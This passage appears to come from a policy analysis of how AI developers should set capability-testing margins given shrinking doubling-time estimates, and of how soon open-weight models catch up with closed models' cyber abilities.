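If the developer tests only every three months, it may not discover that it has passed the starting point until three months later. To allow for that delay with a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have to set the starting point at seven hours, less than a fifth of the dangerous level.

A developer that set its margin in November 2025 using the institute's estimated doubling time of eight months, expecting six months of notice, would get only three and a half months at the revised doubling time of 4.7 months. Since the estimates have been getting shorter, it seems wise to plan for a doubling time shorter than the latest estimate, even though that means preparing some safeguards too early.

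After a model crosses the threshold, its developer can still delay misuse by refusing dangerous requests and vetting the users who need fewer restrictions. That protection weakens once others release models of similar ability as open weights, which anyone can download and run without supervision or a limit on attempts. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones in 2025, and the gap was smaller in later tests. The later tests covered progress only up to February 2026, so open-weight models may take longer to match Mythos Preview and its successors. If the gap stays below six months, companies that depend on a closed model's safeguards have less than six months to strengthen their own defences.
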